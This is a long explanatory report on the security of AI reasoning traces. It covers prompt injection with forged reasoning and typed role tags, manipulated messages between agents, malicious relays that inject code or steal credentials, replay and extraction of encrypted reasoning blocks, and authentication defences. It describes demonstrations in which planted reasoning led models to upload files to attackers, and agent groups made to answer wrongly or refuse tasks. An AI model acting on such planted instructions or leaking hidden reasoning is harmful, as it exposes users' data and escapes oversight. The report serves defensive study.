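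An attacker can also invent a whole conversation inside the tool result, in which the user explains the request over several turns and the assistant agrees to it. On InjecAgent, these conversations worked 7.7% of the time as plain text and 52.3% of the time with typed tags around each turn.

In a variant closer to forged reasoning, the researchers added a short thinking section after the command. It contained only a word of agreement, with no argument and hardly any style. On the three models whose formats include thinking tags, this usually raised the success rate by a further 1 to 12 points, though it lowered the AgentDojo rate on gpt-oss-120b by 3 points.

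These attacks were often easier to notice than forged reasoning. Qwen3-235B completed the user's original task in 81% of AgentDojo runs with no attack, 51% with a plain injection and 28% with typed tags, so a user might notice the unfinished task.

### Why typed tags work at all

Companies that host models usually turn typed tags into ordinary characters, so the model does not receive the special token that marks a real change of role. Software for running open-weight models may skip this step. If the software in these studies skipped it, the model received a real reasoning or user tag in the middle of a tool result. The effect would then show that real tags strongly influence the model, which fits less well with the claim that style outweighs tags.

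Special tokens probably aren't the only reason these attacks work. Chang and colleagues randomly changed 10% of the characters in the tags, which should break up many special tokens, and the attacks still beat plain injections on all three models they tested. Tags from another model's format can also work. Tags copied from gpt-oss raised the success rate against GPT-4o on AgentDojo from 6.4% to 40.1%, although they made attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro less successful. In their first study, Illendula and colleagues found that thinking tags had the largest effect on GLM-5.3-Flash, even though they say newer GLM models separate reasoning from answers in another way.

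The model has to recognise the tags for them to work. When Chang and colleagues replaced the letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, the tags looked almost identical to a person, but the attack's success rate on gpt-oss-120b fell from 51.4% to 0.3%, the same as for a plain injection. They also measured attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier text when it writes the next token. Typed tags raised the attacker's instruction from 49% to 68% of the attention that gpt-oss gave to the two competing instructions. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) describes a similar shift. These measurements fit the idea that the tags give a command more authority, but they do not prove that the extra attention makes the attack succeed.

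Forged reasoning without typed tags led agents to attempt an upload in 56% to 70% of Ye and colleagues' runs, but untagged reasoning never worked more than 10% of the time in the agent study by Illendula and colleagues. Part of the gap must exist because the first study counted attempts and the second counted completed attacks. The models also differ, and newer ones may have learned to distrust reasoning that arrives from outside. Ye and colleagues also paired their forged reasoning with a separate command in the user's voice, while Illendula and colleagues describe their text as a copied trace. When Ye and colleagues applied their probe to one of these paired attacks, the command registered 51% Userness and the reasoning 84% CoTness, so each part resembled a role that the model trusts.

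To reconcile the two results, researchers would need to test the same model on the same task and vary the style, the typed tags and the genuine tags separately. They would also need to record whether the typed tags reached the model as special tokens or ordinary characters, and count both attempts and completed attacks. If typed tags worked only as special tokens, a company could remove most of their effect by correcting the software that assembles the context. If they worked equally well as ordinary characters, the weakness would be in how the model recognises roles, so better handling of special tokens would not fix it.

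## What can go wrong when agents and relays pass traces along?

An altered trace can change what the next agent or model does. The receiver can check whether a plan fits its tools and permissions and whether a message has the right format, but it usually cannot tell whether the sender wrote the reasoning or whether someone changed it on the way.

In separate tests, researchers have altered messages between agents, swapped the reasoning an agent acts on, and built relays that rewrite a provider's responses. Nobody appears to have edited a plain-text trace at a relay and followed its effects through a group of working agents, so part of the answer is inference.

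### Reasoning that clients send back as plain text

Like DeepSeek, several Chinese developers return their models' reasoning as readable text and tell clients to send it back. Kimi's *use thinking models* sets out Moonshot's rules, Z.ai's *thinking mode* covers the GLM models, and MiniMax (2025) describes a similar arrangement for M2.

| Models | Field | What the client should return | Stated result of omitting or editing it |
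|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | reasoning_content | All the reasoning, in every later request, if the requests include tools | An error if it is missing |
| Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | reasoning_content | The complete assistant message, exactly as received | None stated |
| GLM | reasoning_content | The complete, unmodified reasoning in its original order, if the model keeps past reasoning (the default from GLM-5.4) | Worse performance and less reuse of cached text |
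| MiniMax M2 | reasoning_details | The whole field | None stated |

None of these guides describes checking that the returned text matches what the model wrote. With plain text alone, a provider could do this only if it had kept a copy or some kind of fingerprint of the original.

DeepSeek ignores reasoning from turns in which the model called no tool, so an edit there has no effect, but agents call tools constantly. In the guide's sample conversation, the model looks up the date before it fetches a weather forecast for Hangzhou. When the user then asks about Guangzhou, the model reasons that it already knows the date and fetches the forecast without looking the date up again. It got the date from the history that the client sent back. If someone had changed the date throughout that history, the model would probably have fetched the forecast for the wrong day.

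### A planner instructs an executor

In a planner–executor system, one agent divides a request into sub-tasks and another carries them out with tools. *PEAR* (2025), a benchmark for such systems, also includes a memory that supplies the steps taken so far.

Suppose the company splits its office agent in this way. The planner reads the employee's request and the contract. It then tells the executor to email a summary to purchasing and a price list to the supplier, and adds that the employee has approved both. The executor can check that the files exist, that it may send email and that the supplier's address is on an approved list. It cannot check the approval unless it also receives the employee's message. The executor would receive the same text whether the contract had misled the planner or someone had changed the planner's reasoning on the way.

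*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested what an attacker can do by manipulating only the messages that reach one agent. The attacker knew the task, but not how the agents were connected or which models they used. A language model read each message meant for that agent, wrote an instruction designed to serve the attacker's goal, and revised its approach after every exchange. The agents ran on GPT-4o.

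The attacker had three goals. The first was to make the group answer multiple-choice questions in biology and physics with the letter four places after the correct one, such as E instead of A. The second was to make it add a function that scanned the names of the user's files when it did programming tasks. The third was to make it refuse both kinds of task. The table gives the range of success rates across two agent frameworks and two sets of tasks.

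| Goal | Chain of three agents | Tree | Every agent connected | Random connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong letter | 77–93% | 41–52% | 44–73% | 41–61% |
| Hidden function in code | 95–99% | 90–95% | 92–96% | 73–83% |
| Refusal, multiple choice | 90–99% | 80–94% | 89–97% | 71–96% |
| Refusal, programming | 85–94% | 70–84% | 75–96% | 64–85% |

The wrong letter succeeded most often in the chain, probably because the last agent received messages only from the victim, so no honest message contradicted the altered answer. How the agents were connected mattered less for the hidden function. He and colleagues suggest that other agents accepted it easily because it did not interfere with the code they had to write. They also describe refusal as the easier goal on all tasks, but their figures show this only for multiple choice. On programming tasks, the hidden function nearly always had the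 higher success rate.

These were ordinary messages, and GPT-4o does not write a separate reasoning trace. The results are also almost two years old. They show that a group of agents can adopt a manipulated message as its joint answer, but not how often groups of current models would do so.

### Swapping the reasoning

*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) describes a test closer to a handover of traces. An agent managed log files, and the researchers made pairs of histories that differed in whether a file was locked. They then gave the agent one history with the reasoning written for the other.

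When the reasoning matched the file's state, Qwen3-8B moved the unlocked file in 45 of 114 pairs and never moved the locked one. When given the reasoning for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs. Qwen3.5-9B moved the locked file in 41 of 104 pairs under the same conditions, as often as it normally moved an unlocked file. Changing the history while keeping the reasoning fixed changed the agent's decision in at most two pairs. The agents therefore followed the trace almost completely, even though the history recorded the lock.

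Changing only the sentences about the lock altered the agent's decision in only one pair, so the agents seem to have acted on the trace's plan and conclusion rather than on the individual fact. If so, an attacker would have to rewrite the decision, as Hao and colleagues did with their hints. Swapping the reasoning also made little difference in another set of histories, where the agent rarely moved even unlocked files. Both models are small, and a larger one might compare the trace with the record more carefully.

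Where a pipeline puts the planner's text can increase or reduce this influence. DeepSeek-R1, for example, continued the hint from Hao and colleagues as its own decision only when the hint was in the reasoning section. A planner's trace is therefore likely to influence the executor most if the pipeline copies it into the executor's reasoning section. A message that names the planner as the source at least gives the executor a reason to treat the text as not its own.

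### Errors that later agents pass on

Agents also pass honest mistakes to each other, and a planted error could spread the same way. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces the causes of 95 failed runs. Typically, an agent formed a wrong belief about the task and sent it to another agent, and the group then acted on it. The first visible symptom appeared a median of five recorded steps after the original error. In one of the systems, 90% of the runs contained evidence against the error, but the agents had not used it.

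Because all these runs failed, they do not show how often agents catch a mistake. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study by Barrak of a planner, an executor and a critic working together. A flawed first plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. A critic helps less if it runs on the same model as the planner, since it may miss the same mistakes.

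Withholding the traces could also leave mistakes uncaught. *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring* (2026) describes agents that first answer separately, then share their reasoning and revise their answers. One agent's reasoning may help another notice a mistake, but an unsupported statement in it can become a premise for the whole group.

Agents can also lose track of who wrote a message, even when there is no attacker. In a case from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an agent read its own earlier messages in a shared Discord channel and concluded that a second copy of itself had written them. It then began posting its source code to compare itself with the supposed copy.

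### Another model takes over the session

A session may move to another model because the user wants a cheaper one or the first is unavailable. The new model can compare the old reasoning with the messages and tool results in the history. But it cannot verify that the previous model wrote the reasoning, and it may have no other record of why that model rejected an option.

Panfilov and colleagues also measured how much Kimi K3's answers changed when they prefilled its reasoning with Claude's. They used 30 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test that covers many subjects, and prefilled the first 1% of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning about each question. In one example, the prefill was just "This is a known". K3 continued with "AIME problem", as Claude had. Without the prefill, K3 started directly on the geometry.

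The researchers then counted the words and short phrases that K3's answer shared with the opening of Claude's. They drew batches of up to 100 answers and scored the closest match in each batch.

| Model that answers | Source of the fragment | Overlap without it, science and mathematics | Overlap with it | Overlap without it, other subjects | Overlap with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.160 | 0.305 | 0.203 | 0.289 |
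| Inkling | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.205 | 0.217 | 0.239 | 0.241 |
| Kimi K3 | Inkling | 0.337 | 0.359 | 0.263 | 0.272 |

The fragment brought K3's answer closer to Claude's on 29 of the 30 questions, but it hardly changed the answers of Inkling, another open model. A fragment from Inkling hardly changed K3's answers either, so K3 does not simply imitate any model whose reasoning it continues. Panfilov and colleagues wondered whether K3's developers had trained it on Claude's reasoning, but they say their experiment cannot establish this.

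The experiment measured style, and a model can copy Claude's phrasing without accepting a false claim or a harmful plan. Li and Goyal gave models the start of a stronger model's correct reasoning and found that useful content also sometimes transfers poorly.

A replay test is better evidence about actions. Panfilov and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini think about an instruction to back up presentations to an outside address, then planted the encrypted reasoning in a conversation with GPT-5.6 Sol. Asked for a script to add a slide, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote one that also uploaded the presentation to that address. This was a single demonstration, so it shows that a plan can pass between models but not how often this happens.

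### A relay forwards the provider's response

A relay has one encrypted connection to the client and another to the provider, and it reads everything that passes between them as plain text. The client can check that a tool call has a valid format and that its own rules allow the action, but it must trust the relay for the rest. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, point out that an agent cannot tell the provider's exact response from a substitute. Likewise, a provider that accepts plain-text reasoning has to trust whatever history the relay sends.

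Some relays abuse this position. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid relays bought from online marketplaces and shops, and 400 free ones from public communities. One paid relay and eight free ones injected malicious code. Two used triggers to avoid detection, 17 touched Amazon cloud credentials the researchers had planted as bait, and one took cryptocurrency from a wallet the researchers owned.

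An honest operator can also expose its customers by using a leaked key or an insecure relay further along the route. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured decoys to see what would pass through them. They collected 99 credentials across 440 sessions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and in 401 sessions the agent could already act without asking for approval.

A later study, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), was more reassuring about injected code. It tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, screened 3,332 responses to coding and setup requests, and confirmed no injections.

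The two results are compatible. Liu and colleagues found injected code at 9 of 428 relays, or 2.1%. At that rate, a sample of 20 relays would include none that inject code about 65% of the time, since (1 − 0.021)^20 ≈ 0.65. The samples also differed, as Wu and colleagues chose mostly services with public prices and ordinary payment methods. Their single, harmless requests might not trigger an attack that starts only when a session is long or contains credentials.

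They did find other problems:

- Four relays returned tool calls although the request had disabled tools. This did not recur in a second round of tests 11 to 18 days later. A client therefore has to enforce its own permissions and cannot rely on the relay to respect them.
- Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. The relays may have added text to the context or only counted differently, and a customer cannot see which.
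- Nine relays, seven of them cheaper than the official service, gave noticeably different answers from the official model. A different model may have written them, though changed settings or instructions could have the same effect.

If a relay substitutes another model in the middle of a session, the new model continues from the previous model's reasoning, and the customer never learns of the change.

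### Altered code that passes its tests

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, built a relay to measure how much damage one could do. A coding agent receives text for the developer to read and fields for its software to execute. The relay changed one executable field, such as an edit to a file. It then used the customer's key to have the same model reword the surrounding text, so the explanation matched the altered action and still sounded like the model.

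The first experiment used real bug fixes for Django, a framework for building websites. In 69.0% of cases, the altered fix failed a hidden security check but still passed the public tests. On APPS, a larger collection of programming problems, 99.7% of the solutions that passed the public tests contained the weakened behaviour. That figure excludes solutions that failed the tests, and the relay deliberately chose changes that kept the program working, so it mainly shows that these tests give no protection against someone who knows what they check.

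In 89.1% of tasks on ASB, a benchmark of general agent tasks, the relay redirected the agent and the agent still completed the user's request. Prompt injection achieved this in 42.6%. The relay does better because it acts after the model has finished, so it doesn't have to influence the model first, as an injection does.

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, tested four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. They wrote 400 malicious injections and delivered them in four ways:

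1. The relay replaced the entire response with a malicious tool call.
2. It kept the response and added the call at the end.
3. It inserted the call and rewrote the explanation to match.
4. It had the model generate a new response token by token, steering the word choices towards the malicious call.

Without extra protection, the agents stopped none of the attacks. Many developers let their agents run tool calls automatically, so no model checks the call in an altered response before it runs. A list of permitted commands and a review by another language model both helped, but neither fully prevented the attacks.

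### What the relay studies imply for traces

These relay attacks changed tool calls, code and explanations, not reasoning fields. A relay could rewrite plain-text reasoning just as easily, but these attacks' success rates do not apply to that, because software executes an altered tool call directly, whereas an altered trace works only if the model continues from it. The model may notice the change or return to its earlier plan. The swapped reasoning about locked files and the thoughts that Nakash and colleagues planted suggest that an edited decision would often work, but nobody has measured how often it works when a relay makes the edit.

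An attacker who can alter tool calls may have little need to edit the trace, but editing it has two advantages. The model itself writes the harmful call, so the client receives exactly what the provider sent, and comparing the two would not expose the tampering. The edit can also influence many later calls, whereas an altered tool call runs once.

Even an attack on a tool call can end up in the model's history. The client saves the altered response and sends it back with the next request. Unless the relay restores the original on the way, the model reads the added call as something it did itself, with a result that appears to confirm it. Luo et al. and Fu et al. mainly studied the actions that the agent executed, so how this false history affects the model's later reasoning is still an open question.

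### How one altered trace could persist

Suppose a relay adds a claim to the office agent's reasoning that the company has agreed to share its price lists with a certain supplier. The client stores the claim and sends it back with every request. The agent may then save it in a memory file or mention it to another agent. Someone may also publish the session log or resume the session later, and each copy of the claim can remain after the original trace is gone.

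Researchers have demonstrated several of these steps, but with different kinds of text:

| Step | Demonstrated? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Altered reasoning changes the agent's next action | Yes | The swapped reasoning in *Computation, Not Memory* |
| Planted reasoning in a log affects whoever resumes the session | Yes, with an encrypted block that providers no longer accept | Panfilov and colleagues planted a block near the end of a long research log. Claude Opus 4.7 resumed the work and uploaded a file to the attacker after every change. |
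| An agent keeps planted text in memory and passes it on | Yes, but with ordinary text | In *Agents of Chaos*, an outsider planted a link to a set of rules in an agent's memory, and the agent shared it with a second agent unprompted. |
| Agents reword a planted idea as they pass it on | Yes, in a case study that began with a manipulated prompt | *FlowSteer* (2026) |
| An altered trace survives in a summary of the session | No known test | None |
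| One altered trace passes through all these steps | No known test | None |

The outsider in the memory case could still edit the rules after the agent had saved the link, and so could have changed both agents' instructions without touching either agent's memory again.

In *FlowSteer*'s case study, a manipulated prompt influenced how the planner divided the work. The agents then acknowledged the misleading content, restated it in their own words and passed it on until it reached the final answer. A search for the attacker's original wording could miss these restatements.

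Summarisation, the untested step, matters most in long sessions. When a history becomes too long for the context, agent software often has a model replace the older part with a summary. The summary would probably drop a stray remark, but it should keep decisions, such as a supposed agreement with a supplier. The claim would then appear as an established fact, without the reasoning that led to it, and deleting the altered trace would no longer remove it.

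## Does encrypting a trace stop others from misusing it?

Encryption stops a client or relay from editing a trace and makes the trace hard to read, but by itself it does not stop anyone from sending a genuine trace back in the wrong place. In early July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all accepted encrypted blocks from other people's sessions, and a block that carried an unwanted instruction could steer the model that received it. The published attacks had stopped working by August. Other researchers then found a way around OpenAI's fix, and OpenAI blocked that method in late October.

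### What providers want to hide

The main commercial reason for hiding traces is to prevent distillation, the training of one model on another's output. A trace is better training material than an answer alone because it also includes the steps that led to the answer, including the dead ends. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accuses Moonshot of using hundreds of fraudulent accounts and of later trying to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

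Hiding the exact trace makes distillation harder but does not prevent it. Panfilov and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used only GPT-5.4 mini's answers and reasoning summaries. The researchers trained one model to guess the missing reasoning, then trained a small Qwen model on the guesses. The Qwen model solved 76.0% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 68.4% after training on answers alone.

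A trace can also contain harmful material that the answer leaves out. Panfilov and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 to think about which cars are easy to steal, but to answer only with advice for car makers. The answer was harmless, while the hidden reasoning described ways to steal the cars. Developers could train models not to think about such things, but the researchers warn that this might make traces less useful for monitoring.

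### Key, nonce, ciphertext and tag

As of July 2026, no provider had described its method in detail. The blocks look like the product of authenticated encryption, a standard technique that keeps data secret and reveals any change to it. It has four parts:

- The key is a secret number that only the provider has.
- The nonce is a number that the server uses only once with that key, so that two identical traces produce different blocks.
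- The ciphertext is the scrambled trace.
- The authentication tag is a short code that the server computes from the key and the rest of the block. Nobody can compute a valid tag without the key.

The client receives the nonce, the ciphertext and the tag, but never the key. When the client returns the block, the server recomputes the tag. If it matches the one in the block, the server decrypts the trace and gives it to the model. If a relay has changed even one character of the ciphertext, the tags differ and the server returns an error, so a relay could no longer change the recipient in the office agent's notes.

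A block that someone has only moved still passes this test, because its contents are unchanged. The test confirms where the block came from and that nobody has altered it, but doesn't check whether it is where it belongs.

The provider can address this problem by tying each block to its account and conversation, including both in the data from which it computes the tag. Refusing any nonce the server had seen before would not work, because the server would have to keep a record of every nonce and would reject honest clients, which return the same block with every request.

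### Green's replay tests

The cryptographer Matthew Green published tests of these blocks in May 2026, in Cryptography Engineering's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*. He had been setting up an agent when Claude's API returned an error about a signature in a thinking block. He reasoned that tampering must matter if Anthropic protected the blocks against it, and he spent about 20 hours testing them with a coding agent's help.

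OpenAI and Anthropic both returned an error every time Green tried to alter the protected part of a block. Green also could not swap fields between two of Anthropic's blocks. But both providers accepted unaltered blocks in the wrong order, in a different session and even in a different account. OpenAI also accepted them in different models, while Claude models were more selective.

Most replayed blocks had no visible effect, so acceptance alone did not show that the model had read the old reasoning. But in one case, Green had GPT-5.5 reason about a social security number, then replayed the block in a new session on another account. The model produced the same number without being asked for it. A replayed block could therefore influence what the model wrote, though Green's examples do not show how often this happens.

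Green inferred that each provider probably protected all its customers' reasoning with a single key. This is the simplest explanation, but the tests do not prove it. A block's header can identify its key, so a server could use many keys and still accept blocks from the wrong account if it never checked whose they were. Either way, one customer's block could be used by another.

A single key would also make the length of the nonce more important. Green thought the 12-byte nonces in Anthropic's blocks were probably a bit too short. If the server picks them at random, the chance that two of n blocks share a nonce is roughly

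n² / 2⁹⁷

With ten trillion blocks encrypted under one key, the chance of a repeated nonce is about 0.06%. In common forms of authenticated encryption, a repeated nonce can expose information about both traces and help someone forge blocks. This risk is small compared with replay, which did not depend on chance.

Green reported his findings to both companies. OpenAI said it could not reproduce them, and his scripts arrived too late to change that. Anthropic saw no security implications in the replays but said it might add a warning for developers to its documentation. Green thought this was fine, except that it relied on application developers. He still urged both companies to stop blocks from working across sessions and accounts, although he could not say exactly what harm this reuse might cause.

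### Which blocks each provider accepted

Two months later, Panfilov and colleagues found much broader compatibility, with all three providers accepting blocks from other sessions and other users. The table shows which blocks also worked in other models in July 2026.

| Provider | Blocks from other models | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Worked in nearly every combination | Blocks from Claude Fable 5 worked only in Fable 5 |
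| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 models could use blocks from one another and from earlier models | GPT-5.6 blocks did not work in earlier models, which could use only their own |
| Google | Worked in every combination in the main test | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did not respond to blocks from the 2.5 series |

This had an ordinary use, since a session that moved to another model could continue from the existing reasoning.

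Under the exceptions, no other model accepted Fable 5's traces, and only GPT-5.6 models accepted GPT-5.6 traces. But the exceptions did not stop these models from accepting other models' traces. Fable 5 accepted blocks from the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and the GPT-5.6 models accepted blocks from o4-mini. An attacker could therefore have a cheap, less careful model write the reasoning and a stronger one act on it.

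The models also differed in where they accepted a block. All the GPT and Gemini models tested, and Anthropic's 4.5 models, continued directly from a block placed in the current turn. A block in an earlier turn worked only on models that keep old reasoning, such as Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and the GPT-5.6 series.

### An unwanted instruction inside a genuine block

Suppose an attacker wanted the office agent to send out a price list and had access to a relay that forwarded the agent's requests. Under the July 2026 rules, the attacker could have used their own account to make a model think about sending price lists to an outside address, then added the resulting block to the office agent's history. The server would have presented the block to the model as its own earlier thinking, and the company would have seen only unreadable characters.

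Panfilov and colleagues demonstrated this kind of attack twice. In the first, described in the previous section, a block from o4-mini led GPT-5.6 Sol to add an upload to a script for editing a presentation.

The second experiment used a long run from PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents do the research work of training a language model. The researchers had Haiku 4.5 think about an instruction to keep notes on the research methods and upload them after each update. They planted the resulting thinking block near the end of the run, then had Opus 4.7 resume the run in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Opus 4.7 uploaded the notes to the attacker's server after every change.

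These demonstrations show that a genuine block could carry an instruction into another session, another task and a stronger model. Panfilov and colleagues give no success rate for either demonstration, so they do not show how reliable the attack was. They also did not plant the same instruction in plain text, which would have shown how much the reasoning block added.

The block hid the instruction, but the model's resulting actions were still visible. A careful user could have found the upload in the finished script, and the research agent had to run a command to send its notes. A monitor that looked for suspicious instructions in the conversation would have found none, but one that checked outgoing connections could have stopped both attacks without reading the trace.

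### Reading the hidden text

The encryption also failed to keep traces secret, though nobody broke the cipher. The server must decrypt a model's earlier reasoning before the model can use it, so the model always has access to the hidden text. Panfilov and colleagues moved encrypted blocks from strong models into weaker ones from the same provider and got the weaker models to write out the decrypted text.

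The researchers could not check the recovered traces against the originals, so they compared each trace's length with the provider's count of reasoning tokens. Across 120 programming problems for each model, the typical recovered trace matched the count, and 82% to 89% of traces, depending on the provider, were within 5% of it. This suggests that the models copied the traces nearly in full, though a matching length does not prove that every word was right.

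They then applied the method to 315,320 blocks from public session logs and recovered 182 credentials, such as passwords and access keys. About one session in 20 exposed at least one sensitive item. Some agents had repeated secrets in their reasoning because the user had asked for them to be removed. Those secrets remained in the encrypted reasoning after they were gone from the visible text, and the person who published the log had no way to check for them. The researchers advise people to delete all reasoning blocks before sharing a log. Secrets in blocks that are already public should be treated as exposed, even though the attack no longer works.

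Green found another leak that does not depend on replay, so limiting where a block works would not close it. Encryption hides what a trace contains but not how long it is. Green told a model to keep a number secret, then asked it to do a long calculation if a particular binary digit of the number was 1 and a short one if it was 0. The visible answer was the same either way, but the amount of reasoning differed. Over 80 trials, ten for each of eight digits, the differences in length indicated the secret number. Response times gave a similar signal, so an attacker might not need to see the block.

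### What providers changed, and what still worked

Panfilov and colleagues reported their attacks to the providers before publication. All of them acknowledged the report, and by August 2026 the attacks no longer worked. Co-author Luca Beurer-Kellner explains in a summary of the study that providers had tightened their checks, for example by making a block valid only for the conversation and model that produced it.

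By then, other people had already been extracting traces. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes a campaign that began in the first week of July or earlier. The operators manipulated interactions with the models until the models reproduced protected reasoning. They did not break OpenAI's encryption or enter a database. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence, as Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

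OpenAI's first fix was also narrower than Beurer-Kellner's example suggests. *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling* (Becker, 2026) describes an August test in which the security company Xint confirmed that the original attack no longer worked, but found that OpenAI was only preventing a block from moving to a different model.

Xint got around this with compaction, a feature in which a model shortens a long conversation and returns the result as a second kind of encrypted block. The model that wrote the reasoning also did the compaction, so the new check did not apply. Xint had that model copy the reasoning into the compacted block. Two older models then accepted the block and printed its contents. OpenAI deployed a fix on 23 October and paid Xint $6,000, but did not disclose what it changed.

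Xint tested whether it could read reasoning, but not whether it could plant an instruction. However, OpenAI's server accepted the reasoning even after the researchers had removed the original task from the history, so someone might have been able to move a block between conversations that used the same model. A compacted block that worked in another conversation might also have carried a planted instruction into it. Nobody appears to have published a test of either possibility.

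OpenAI reported further progress on 20 November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. In OpenAI's own internal attacks, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026). If a client edits an earlier message, the API now drops the reasoning that followed it. Classifiers also check whether a model is leaking its reasoning through the text it sends to tools.

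The 0.2% figure measures how well OpenAI keeps its traces secret, not how well its models resist planted ones. Dropping reasoning after an edit should also hinder an attacker who moves a block into another conversation, but the figure does not test this. Anthropic has also tied its newest models' reasoning blocks to the preceding conversation. The next section explains how such checks work.

### Should users be able to read the trace?

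Beurer-Kellner argues that encryption protects vendors but leaves their customers worse off. Neither the user nor a scanning program can find an instruction that someone has planted in an encrypted block, though either might find it in a plain-text trace. Users also cannot see which of their secrets a block contains or how its contents affected the model's actions.

O'Shei also complains that customers pay for reasoning tokens they can't read, and that a trace often shows the first sign that an agent is going wrong. Without a readable trace, an agent that has stopped following orders may run longer before anyone notices.

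The summaries that providers offer are a poor substitute for the full trace. Panfilov and colleagues compared a summary of Opus 4.8's reasoning on a geometry problem with the recovered trace. According to the summary, the model worked through the problem step by step, but in the trace it recognised a competition problem and stated the correct answer before calculating anything. Summaries also give little protection against a planted block. In Green's tests, only the opaque fields of Anthropic's blocks resisted changes, so an attacker could probably have replaced a revealing summary with a harmless one.

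However, readable traces would give competitors training material that providers want to withhold. OpenAI presents this as a safety problem as well as a commercial one, because a student model could learn skills useful for cyberattacks. According to O'Shei, OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, and those that learned from exact traces did better than those that learned from summaries. Readable traces would also expose harmful details like those in the car example.

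A provider could, however, protect a trace from editing without making it unreadable, by sending it as plain text with an authentication tag. The client could then read every word, and any change would still produce an error. The remaining reasons for encryption are therefore concerns about distillation and harmful content. These concerns are strongest for the most capable models, and Panfilov and colleagues suggest that providers consider ending encryption for older ones.

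Another option is to delete the reasoning after each turn, which some Qwen models support. An attacker would then have no old reasoning block to steal or replay, but the model would have to work out again anything it had not put in its answer. That could be acceptable for a short chat, but it could mean a lot of repeated work for an agent that runs for hours.

While traces are encrypted, only the provider can search them for planted instructions. The provider decrypts every block before the model reads it, so it could search the trace without showing it to anyone. The classifiers that O'Shei describes look for reasoning being sent out to tools, not for planted instructions arriving in the client's request.

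## How can a system check that a trace is authentic and in its place?

A provider can compute a trace's authentication tag from both the trace and the account, model and conversation history it belongs to, so that the trace works only in that context. A company that uses a relay needs further protection, because a tag on the reasoning does not stop the relay from changing a tool call. These methods only establish where a trace came from, so a harmful plan that the model wrote after reading a malicious document still passes every check.

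### Adding the context to the tag

Authenticated encryption can protect extra information without hiding it. Cryptographers call this the associated data. The provider encrypts a trace as

(C, T) = Enc_K(N, trace; A)

where K is the secret key, N the nonce, C the ciphertext and T the authentication tag. T now also depends on A, the associated data.

For the nth block in a conversation, the associated data could be

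A_n = (user, conversation, model, h_n)

h_n = H(instructions, tool definitions, all messages before block n)

H is a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. Finding two texts with the same fingerprint is practically impossible.

When the client returns the block, the server rebuilds A. It takes the user's account from the API key and the model from the request, and hashes the messages before the block. It then recomputes the tag with the new A, and the result matches T only if the context is unchanged.

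In a stateless API, the conversation identifier is the weakest part of A. The server keeps no record of conversations, so the client has to supply the identifier, and an attacker who copies a block can copy its identifier too. The server computes the hash itself, however, from the same messages it is about to give the model.

### Three turns and five changes

Suppose an employee asks the office agent for a summary of a contract, then for an email to purchasing, then for a list of deadlines. The model writes one block of reasoning for each request: B1, B2 and B3. When the employee sends a fourth message, the client returns all three blocks with the rest of the history.

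The blocks have the same account, conversation and model in their associated data, but different hashes. h_1 covers the company's instructions, the tool definitions and the request for a summary. h_2 also covers the summary and the request for an email, and h_3 covers everything up to the request for deadlines.

The table compares three ways of protecting the blocks against five changes. In the last two changes, someone copies the entire conversation, as they might with a leaked session log.

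| Change | One global key, no associated data | Key plus account, conversation and model | Key plus history hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip one byte in B2 | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Swap B1 and B2 | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Put B2 in another conversation on the same account | Missed | Caught, unless the attacker also copies the identifier | Caught |
| Send the whole conversation from another account | Missed | Caught | Missed |
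| Send the whole conversation to another model | Missed | Caught | Missed |

Flipping a byte changes C, so the tag no longer matches under any of the three designs. After the swap, the server computes h_2 for B1's new position, but B1's tag depends on h_1, so the tag does not match. The hash does not detect the last two changes because the messages are identical. A provider that wants to detect all five changes therefore needs both the identifiers and the hash.

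Separate keys for each account would also detect a trace moved from one account to another. In Cryptography Engineering, Green gives another reason to prefer them. With a global key, every customer's reasoning depends on one key that rarely changes, even if the customer has asked the provider to retain nothing.

An account usually identifies a company rather than a person. All the office agent's users share the company's account, so the account check cannot distinguish one employee's block from another's. Green advises companies that offer a chat interface to prevent users from inserting reasoning blocks into the request.

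The hash can also miss changes made by a relay. It shows that the history matches what the server received earlier, which may not be what the client sent. If a relay changes a message the first time it appears and repeats the change in every later request, the hashes always match.

### The check that Anthropic uses

On Anthropic's newest models, a reasoning block is valid only while the instructions, the tool definitions and every earlier message stay the same. If any of these change, the API either returns an error or drops the affected blocks and lets the model answer without them, depending on a setting. The response lists any dropped blocks, and OpenRouter suggests logging this list to find edits to the transcript.

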